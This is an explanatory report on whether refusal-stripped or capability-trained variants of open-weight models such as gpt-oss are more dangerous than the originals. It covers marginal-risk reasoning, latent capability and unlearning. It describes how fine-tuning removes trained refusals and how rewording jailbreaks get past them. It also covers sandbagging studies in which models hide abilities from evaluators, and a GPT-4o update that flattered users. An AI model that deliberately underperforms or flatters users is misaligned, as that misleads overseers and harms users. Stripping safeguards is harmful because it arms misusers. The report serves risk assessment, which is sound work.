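# When a fine-tuned or refusal-stripped AI model is more dangerous than the original

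## Background: how models learn to refuse and how they are modified

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing a model, its developer usually trains it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or writing malicious software. Other people then make modified copies. Some copies refuse almost nothing, while others have been trained further in a field such as biology or hacking and perform better in it than the original. Both kinds look more dangerous than the original, but it is hard to say in what sense they are, because the original could already do much of what they can do.

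In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Before the release, researchers at the company made a copy of the larger model that refused almost no unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a copy can keep its general abilities, as measured on tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. The released model scored zero on one set of long written biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score did not show how much biology it knew. Any answers from a copy without refusals would draw on knowledge already in the released model. One can argue that the copy is no more dangerous because the change added no knowledge, or that it is more dangerous because it gives people answers the released model withholds.

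### Weights, pretraining and refusal

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. The larger gpt-oss model has roughly 120 billion weights. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan, likens weights to the knobs and dials of a machine, though nobody sets them by hand. A training program runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this an enormous number of times. A model's knowledge about viruses and its tendency to refuse questions about them both come from training, not from hand-written code. Both are stored in the same weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change either.

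A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and train it to predict what comes next. To predict the next word of a microbiology paper well, the network has to learn some microbiology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models acquired most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and others in which that knowledge proved difficult to remove.

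Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a dangerous question, the model may answer it or write more questions of the same sort, since either could plausibly follow in a document. It has no tendency to refuse and only a weak tendency to answer.

The habits come from a second stage, post-training. Developers show the model examples of requests paired with good responses and train it to produce similar ones. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and the training process rewards those that human judges or an automatic check rate well and penalises the rest. These methods turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. They also teach it to refuse, because the examples and ratings include harmful requests for which the good response is to decline. WYSU describes large numbers of workers teaching models when and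 how to do so. Post-training changes how a model responds to requests far more than it changes what the model knows, and the puzzle about gpt-oss depends on that fact.

After refusal training, models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. A user can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request, even as a poem. This rewording, known as a jailbreak, doesn't change the model's weights, so later users face the same refusals as before, but a change to the weights is permanent in every copy that has it.

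The usual way to make such a change is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, it needs a small fraction of the data and computing power of pretraining. Developers use it to teach refusal, which other people undo with more fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also undo refusal by accident. Casper and colleagues include harmless fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released. Some people edit the weights directly instead of training the model.

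Sources use the term "base model" in two ways. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means the product of pretraining. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose makers have removed the refusals, uses it for any finished model that somebody has modified. OpenAI also uses it this way in a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its user forum, where it promises that customers' fine-tuned models will run until the "underlying base model" is retired. The distinction matters here because a finished model has usually learned to refuse and a pretrained model has not. This report uses "pretrained model" for the product of pretraining, "original model" or "original" for the model that someone modifies, as its developer finished it, and "variant" for any copy of the original with changed weights.

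### Two kinds of variant and their makers

A refusal-stripped variant is a copy of a model that somebody has changed so that it no longer declines harmful requests, without trying to teach it anything. A capability-trained variant is a copy that somebody has trained further to perform better in a particular field. Wallace and colleagues make the same distinction and produced both kinds. Their strongest biology variant had its refusals removed and also received extra training in biology, and both changes raised its scores. Comparing only the original's score with the variant's therefore does not show how much each change contributed.

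Developers remove refusals to measure the worst that anyone could do with a model before they decide whether to release it. Refusals make that measurement inaccurate. Wallace and colleagues fault reports on earlier open releases for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, because a determined attacker will modify the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that testing should cover the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make. A version that the developer itself makes to comply with every request is called "helpful-only". Developers of models that nobody can download also use helpful-only versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions one that the company used to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign.

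Outside researchers make variants to check the developers' safeguards. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 popular downloadable models and found that all of them could be modified to get past their safeguards, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and counted 3,471 refusal-stripped variants published between January 2024 and early March 2026, excluding repackaged copies. They came from at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published exactly one, which suggests this is more a hobby than an industry. Many people want these variants because they dislike refusals. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable,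 and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. Others want the variants for pornography. Some of the activity is commercial. For example, 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a variant from a well-known producer and sells access to it.

Security professionals complain that a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use for testing a network's defences, because such testing means attacking the network. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said that police may use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

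Some of the people refusals were meant to stop also seek out these models. WYSU reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and that a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a refusal-removal tool. These are anecdotes, and better evidence is scarce because outsiders can't easily see how people use models on their own computers. The closest thing to a count is from 10a Labs, which found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such a model. It classed 37% as general chatbots and 16% as cybersecurity tools. In a separate classification by purpose, it labelled 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. Its standard for "malicious" is loose, covering not only hacking, fraud and malware but also any content that specifically exploits the missing safeguards. These percentages also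 don't measure use, since one popular chatbot may have more users than a hundred abandoned hacking tools.

The makers of capability-trained variants are an even more mixed group, since most of them intend no harm. A laboratory that trains a model on molecular biology and a security firm that trains one to find software flaws both make such variants. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous ability can be a by-product of training for general science or cybersecurity skills. Some makers do intend harm. Casper and colleagues cite text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

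### Who can reach the weights

Making a variant requires access to the weights, and developers differ in how much access they give. The *International AI Safety Report* sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the weights, the training data and the code. Nearly all variants are made in one of three situations.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change them. Many people call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because developers tend to withhold the training code and data. Fine-tuning needs only the weights and some new examples, so this hardly hinders someone who wants to make a variant. Open-weight models include gpt-oss, Meta's Llama models and many models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The report estimates that the best open-weight models trail the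 best closed ones by less than a year.

With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. Outsiders type requests into an app or send them from their own software. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) notes that the quick methods of removing refusals cannot easily be used on Claude or ChatGPT, because outsiders have no access to the underlying model. Outsiders can still try jailbreaks, and the developer can make any variant it likes.

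A fine-tuning service falls between the two. A customer uploads training examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can then send requests to the resulting variant but never holds a copy of it. The developer can inspect the examples, reject the job, monitor how the customer uses the variant and switch it off. This control has gaps. Casper and colleagues observe that several published demonstrations of tampering used such services. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would restrict new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform from January 6, 2027. Active customers can keep training until that date, and their existing variants will keep running for as long as the original models do.

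### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

Refusals are only one of the protections on a commercial chatbot. Much of the rest is ordinary software and staff work outside the model, so a copy of the weights does not include it.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | They remain until someone changes the weights |
| Gaps in knowledge, from filtering the pretraining data | In the weights | They remain, though further training may fill them |
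| Filters that block harmful requests or answers | Around the model | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring, identity checks, account bans | In the developer's service | They do not apply |
| Corrections and withdrawal | On the developer's servers | Existing copies stay as they were |

Some developers remove hazardous material from the text before pretraining, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if it stops refusing requests. The results vary. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, cutting several biology-related datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut.

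Anthropic's recent releases show how much can depend on the outer layer. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two products made from one model. The Anthropic system card states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer, and organisations in those fields must apply to use it. Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.1 are strict enough to block some harmless requests too. Because the two share the same weights, Mythos is not a variant of Fable, and a thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

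The developer of an open-weight model can publish filters with it, and responsible users may well want them, but nobody has to turn them on. Without them, the remaining obstacles are the original model's refusals and any gaps in its knowledge, and a person who downloads the model can try to get around the refusals or fill the gaps without anyone watching.

The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

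## What it means for a variant to be more dangerous

People who disagree about whether a refusal-stripped copy of gpt-oss is more dangerous than the released model are often answering different questions. Some are asking what a person could do with the copy once they had it, and others are asking how much more harm the world should expect because the copy exists. Removing the childproof cap from a bottle of pills makes the bottle more dangerous to any small child who finds it, but it changes little in a house where only adults live, because everyone there could already open it.

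Safety engineers make a similar distinction between hazard and risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of both from international standards. A hazard has an inherent property that can cause harm, as high voltage and pathogens do. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A variant's score on a biology test is evidence about the hazard, but the risk also depends on who gets the variant, what they had before and what other obstacles they face. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, makes the same point about models in general, that risk doesn't depend on the model alone and can change with the conditions of use. Ziosi and colleagues criticise AI companies for setting their limits mostly by capability, which captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out the circumstances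 that make it likely.

From here on, "added hazard" means the expected harm if the variant exists minus the expected harm if only the original does. (Engineers would call this a difference in risk.) A variant can be far more dangerous than the original in a user's hands and still have almost no added hazard. For example, a new copy of a popular open model with its refusals removed will answer nearly anything, but people who wanted such a model could already find thousands on Hugging Face.

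### The argument that a variant adds nothing

The case for saying that a variant adds no hazard has three premises:

1. The capability is already in the original's weights.
2. Anyone who could misuse the variant also has the original.
3. They can convert the original into the variant at negligible cost.

If all three are true, anyone who would misuse the variant could do the same harm without it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the general principle that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

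For the argument to hold, conversion has to be easy only for people who would otherwise succeed in a serious crime. Most people have never modified a model and wouldn't know how to begin, which looks like the argument's weakest point, but conversion is one of the easier steps in such a crime. A person who wants to make a biological weapon must also get hold of materials, do delicate laboratory work and escape notice, and somebody who can't manage the conversion probably can't manage the rest. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that the stronger places to intervene may come later.

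This answer is more convincing for weapons than for scams. A model can write an entire fraudulent message, and the sender needs no laboratory. When a model can do most of a task, finding one that doesn't refuse may be the hardest remaining step.

Each premise also depends on the facts of the case. The assumption that the original model already has the capability is most reliable for a refusal-stripped variant. It may be partly false for a capability-trained variant, depending on how much effort it would take to bring out the same ability in the original.

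Whether misusers have the original depends on how the developer released it. They don't have a closed-weight model unless someone steals or leaks the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models, and would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

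The effort of conversion is harder to judge, because whether it is "negligible" depends on who is doing it. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so designers of tamper-resistant models can only hope to make the work onerous. The *International AI Safety Report* says many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated users as the greater concern.

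In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators should specify the potential misuser before they begin testing. Zhang describes this person by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Technical sophistication and knowledge of the field need to be considered separately because a trained virologist could manage the laboratory work without knowing how to alter a language model. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that anyone unable to convert the model would fail at a later step anyway.

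Even people who could convert the original may not do so. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a similar argument, that a company can weaken its safeguards without adding risk once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They conclude that, for misuse, this holds only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They question whether bad actors would know about the riskier model or always find it easy to switch, and think two models together are probably more useful than one. Similar doubts apply to variants. Someone whose request the original refuses may not know that refusals can be removed until they come across a variant.

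### Adding up over groups of people

The premises can be true of some people and false of others, so it helps to divide potential misusers into groups and add up the results:

**added hazard = the sum, over all groups, of (number of people in the group × harm per misuser × rise in the probability of misuse once the variant exists)**

A misuser here is someone who gets dangerous help from the model. The harm is whatever that help adds to what the person would have done without it.

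Risk modellers already use this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk when nobody uses language models, estimated from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement, and then works out how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds separate scenarios for attackers at different levels, from phishing to, at a higher level, ransomware attacks on small firms. Its estimate of added risk assumes that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI, but the dispute about a variant is over how many people would do so.

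Suppose that the original is open and that 1,110 people would like to misuse it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | People | Probability of misuse with the original only | Probability once the variant exists | Expected misusers with the original only | Expected misusers once the variant exists | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Skilled amateurs | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
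| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 1,110 | | | 49 | 139 | 90 |

The experts can convert the original themselves, so a ready-made variant makes no difference to them. Many of the amateurs would have given up or botched the conversion, and the variant spares them that work. Most novices fail either way, but there are so many of them that the few it helps add up. Overall, the variant raises the expected number of misusers from 49 to 139, and none of the extra 90 is an expert.

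The formula uses the absolute rise in probability. The relative rise would be misleading here, because the novices' probability rises fivefold and the amateurs' less than threefold, yet the amateurs account for more of the added misusers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

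Now suppose the original is closed and somebody leaks a refusal-stripped variant. Nobody outside the company had the weights before, so, leaving jailbreaks aside, the leak raises the expected number of misusers from 0 to 139, including the nine experts.

So far each misuser has counted the same, but suppose an expert does 100 units of harm, a skilled amateur 10 and a novice 1. When the original is open, the variant now adds 500 units through the amateurs and 40 through the novices, so the novices' share of the added hazard falls from 44% to about 7%. The weighting also widens the gap between open and closed. The leak goes from about one and a half times as bad as the variant of the open model to more than three times as bad (1,750 units against 540), with nine experts responsible for just over half of the leak's harm.

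These weights would not hold for every model. A model that could guide a beginner through work that normally takes an expert would raise the novices' weight towards the experts'. For something like a pandemic, harm per misuser is an average over very many failures and perhaps one success, so nobody can estimate it with much confidence.

In the same example, if conversion really took no effort for anyone, the amateurs would reach 0.8 and the novices 0.05 with the original alone. All 139 misusers would be there from the day of its release, and the variant would add none. Anyone who defends variants of an open model by arguing that they take no effort to make must therefore accept that the original's refusals protected nobody. The hazard would still exist, but it would come from the decision to release the original.

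### The choice of baseline

The figure of 90 comes from comparing the variant with the original. Suppose another developer has already released an equally capable model without refusals, and all the skilled amateurs know about it but none of the novices do. The amateurs are then already at 0.8, so the variant adds only 40 misusers, all of them novices. If we compare the variant with a world without AI, the figure is 139.

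Each of these figures is right for a different decision. Somebody deciding whether to publish the variant should compare it with what is already available, including the original and every rival model. A developer deciding whether to release the original should count the variants that other people will make from it. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added in total should compare what people can do with AI to what they could already do with textbooks and a search engine.

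Analysts use other baselines too. Williams and colleagues mention human performance on the same task, the models available at an earlier date, and a company's own previous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI, typically compare a model with internet searches.

Whether a variant counts as more dangerous can depend on what it is compared with. Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A variant of gpt-oss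 that answered such questions freely might add a good deal to what people can find through an internet search, but it would add very little to what equally willing variants of the Chinese models could provide.

Developers do not always say which comparison they are making. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

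### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues offer a method for making such comparisons. They define marginal risk as the extra risk society faces because of open models, relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, also analysed marginal risks in its 2024 report on open weights. The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
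2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences already in place.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond that.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded only that the studies failed on their own to show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. The gaps help explain why people who studied the same danger disagreed. One group showed that open models could give accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens, while another pointed out that the information was already on the internet.

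They then tried the method on two cases. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. Two years later, as Zhang notes, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns. The 2024 judgment is therefore a poor guide to current models, even if the method still works.

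Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but that took some skill. The researchers write that making them becomes "much easier for nonexperts" once somebody publishes an image model fine-tuned for the purpose. As in the worked example, the ready-made variant matters most to people who couldn't have made it themselves.

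They consider it infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, because many can run on a phone or a laptop, but they call it feasible and warranted to crack down on the distribution of versions tailored for abuse. A variant's added hazard may therefore be easier to reduce than the original's, at least when it comes from people who rely on finding a ready-made copy.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits, it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and it cannot make developers and online platforms work together.

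### Small steps that add up

A low marginal risk can also mislead when there are many releases. In the invented example, suppose a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 15 expected misusers. Someone publishes a tool that makes conversion easier, and others follow with a finished variant, a smaller copy for laptops, a phone app, a free website and a version in more languages. If each adds 15, the regulator approves all six, and expected misusers rise from 49 to 139 even though no one decided to accept a total increase of 90.

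*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let overall risk grow exponentially, and calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can lower the marginal risk of each release without slowing down by taking smaller steps. Increases also add up across developers, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, total risk rises by about 10%.

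Williams and colleagues also fear a race to the bottom when companies measure themselves against competitors, because the least careful company then sets the standard for the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this could happen even before any company releases a model. If companies may include the models they expect from rivals in the comparison, each can justify acting recklessly by saying that the others will.

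One reply is that risks from several sources don't simply add up. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and its AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The post's author accepted the correction.

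However, the same arithmetic shows that marginal figures can mislead. Each of the three adds less than three percentage points by participating, yet together they produce a risk of almost 90%. The same is true of duplicate variants. If fifty interchangeable copies are online, deleting any one of them protects nobody, though the fifty together may account for all 90 added misusers. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each operator could argue that its mine made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

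A better defence of marginal risk is that decision-makers need to know what difference their choice would make. If a dangerous model is already available and easy to use, expensive safeguards on an equivalent one may achieve little. Williams and colleagues consider marginal assessment generally sensible, and easier than measuring total risk because catastrophes are rare and evidence is scarce. They object to using competitors' models as the baseline. Problems arise when regulators or companies treat a series of separate approvals as approval of the total risk.

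They could instead hold the baseline fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, so that each new increase in risk is added to all the earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this could cause careful developers to fall behind if others continue with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", and regards the choice as unresolved. European transport regulation has a stricter rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This prohibits even small increases in risk, but it would be an odd fit for AI, where the existing state of the art includes thousands of models that refuse almost nothing.

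Another option is to cap the total risk from all releases. The LessWrong post suggests that one could permit a certain rate of increase, though its author had not seen anyone propose this. *CENTRY* sets out a "risk budget", but it limits what each component of one AI system may contribute, not the combined risk of many releases. A shared budget would be hard to enforce for variants of open models, because more than a thousand people and groups would be drawing on it and few of them are accountable to anyone.

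That leaves much of the work to the developer of the original model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further. It recommends setting explicit triggers for new evaluations. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers of open-weight models have to do most of that preparation before release because they cannot recall the weights.

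## When a capability counts as already present in the weights

The argument that a variant adds no hazard assumes that the capability is already in the original's weights. This is hard to check from outside, because a model that refuses to answer and a model that can't answer may both score zero. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well across typical examples, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't itself supply the ability, so a prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

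That definition covers what a user can get by prompting. People who hold the weights can also train the model. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition excludes abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, and those are the abilities in dispute when someone makes a variant.

### Degrees of latency

Suppose someone wants a model's help with a dangerous subject. The possible cases run from easy to hard:

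1. The model answers a plain request.
2. It refuses or fumbles the plain request, but answers when the user rephrases it.
3. It answers only after brief further training on material that contains none of the knowledge at issue.
4. It answers only after somebody has taught it the subject.

An ability is clearly present if the model shows it on a plain request and was barely present if someone has to teach it, but there is no obvious place to draw a line between the two. Even a single fact can be partly stored. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model to match medical terms with their catalogue numbers. The best predictor of how fast the model learned a pair was whether it already held the pair weakly, in a form that its most likely answer did not reliably reveal.

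The hard end of the scale has no natural limit either. Every pretrained model began as a network of random weights, so even random weights become capable with enough training. A latent ability therefore has to be one that takes little training to bring out compared with training a model from scratch. Otherwise, every sufficiently large network would have every ability latent in it.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make that comparison exact. They measure the complexity of a task by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. A program that can use a trained model may be much shorter than one that starts from nothing, and the saving is the amount of information the model holds about the task:

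**information in the model = length of shortest program without the model − length of shortest program with it**

In one test on school mathematics, the pretrained models began with between 2.6% and 29.6% of answers correct. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. That program is too small to contain a course in arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must have come from pretraining. When the researchers started from random weights in a smaller Olmo3 model, the best score they could reach was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same model after pretraining.

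Whether a capability counts as already present also depends on how well the model has to perform. Raising Olmo3 32B from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program the size of a small image file, about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. A variant's performance up to one level can therefore come from an ability the original already had, and its performance above that level from what the variant's maker added.

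No one can compute the shortest possible program, so these figures are only upper limits. The researchers also could not estimate how long a program would have to be without any model. They measured the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, which may be what stops a real person. They still suggest using the measure to judge open-weight releases, since releasing a model that holds little information about a dangerous task does not make the task easier.

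### Information or permission

For an actual variant, a simpler test is whether the new training supplied the information or only made the model use information it already had. This is the dictionary test applied to training material instead of prompts.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the two kinds of training to look different. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model learns from each example, they record how badly it predicts the answer, in bits. They add up these figures and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

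**information absorbed = total bits for the training answers, each measured before the model learns from it − (number of examples × bits per new answer after training)**

Suppose the model takes 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits to encode four training answers, and afterwards takes 1 bit to encode each new answer. It has absorbed 12 − 4 = 8 bits. If the answers were random, the model might memorise them, but it would predict new ones no better than before, and the expected number of bits absorbed would be zero.

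A single example can be enough when the model only has to pick out a skill it already has. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration shows which kind of reply to give. Teaching a new skill takes more examples because they have to cover the whole subject. If a task depends on 100 separate facts and each example shows one of them at random, seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average. *Bits That Count*, a companion study that tested these ideas on real models, found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar standard.

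However, if a model gains an ability after a little training, that does not prove it already had the ability, because even a little training can supply the information it lacked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and others in which training on one winning game of noughts and crosses took most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had been shown.

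Evaluators can guard against this by testing the model on things the training could not have taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test models whose makers tried to erase certain facts. They choose facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They retrain the model on some of these facts and then ask it about the rest. If it answers correctly, the information must still have been in the weights before retraining.

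Deeb and Roger prefer this to measuring how fast a model relearns, since nobody knows what speed would show that a fact was hidden rather than removed. For example, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a secret out of a model, and one training step on the secret brought it back, while the unedited model needed two steps to reach the same threshold. The speed alone is weak evidence that the secret had stayed in the weights, because the training material contained it. The secret was also still fully detectable in the edited model's internal activity, which is better evidence.

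### Abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can study the easy side of this test by hiding an ability they know a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

Fine-tuning usually needed little data to restore a password-locked model's performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area often unlocked others, even when each area had its own password. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning was unlocking an ability already present in the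 weights.

Recovery failed in two situations. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, adding more of them did not raise performance to its hidden level. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the coding ability but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a good answer to reward. An evaluator who runs into either problem could wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability that is only hard to reach.

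It is also unclear how well artificially locked abilities represent abilities that are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to excel at the tasks, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment with very small networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later. The amount of data was still small, but the difference suggests that the usual locks are relatively easy to remove.

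Later work has mostly confirmed the main result. Taylor and colleagues had one team build models that hid their abilities and another team try to find them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was hiding it. One of these models hid its ability only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not restore that ability. Training it on a demonstration from those exercises raised its score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so some of the gain must have come from something other than undoing the lock. Models that weren't hiding any ability sometimes improved too.

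Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden performance did not return, and most scores got worse. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden performance with this kind of training, often using material much closer to the tests. A low score from a refusal-stripped variant is therefore weak evidence that the original lacks the ability.

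*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a way to recover a model's hidden abilities using its internal activity when it answers honestly. The method worked about as well as fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models, but fell short on a model with an extra safeguard that scrambles internal processing. For the locked models, that activity came from runs with the password, which an outsider would not have.

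### Knowledge that developers try to remove

Password locks are artificial, but developers do sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. Some methods train the model to do worse on the unwanted material, and others disrupt its internal activity when the material comes up. Afterwards the model seems ignorant of the subject and answers questions about it incorrectly instead of refusing them.

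Deeb and Roger tested several methods for erasing knowledge from a model. Retraining on some of the facts that were meant to be erased recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the others, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

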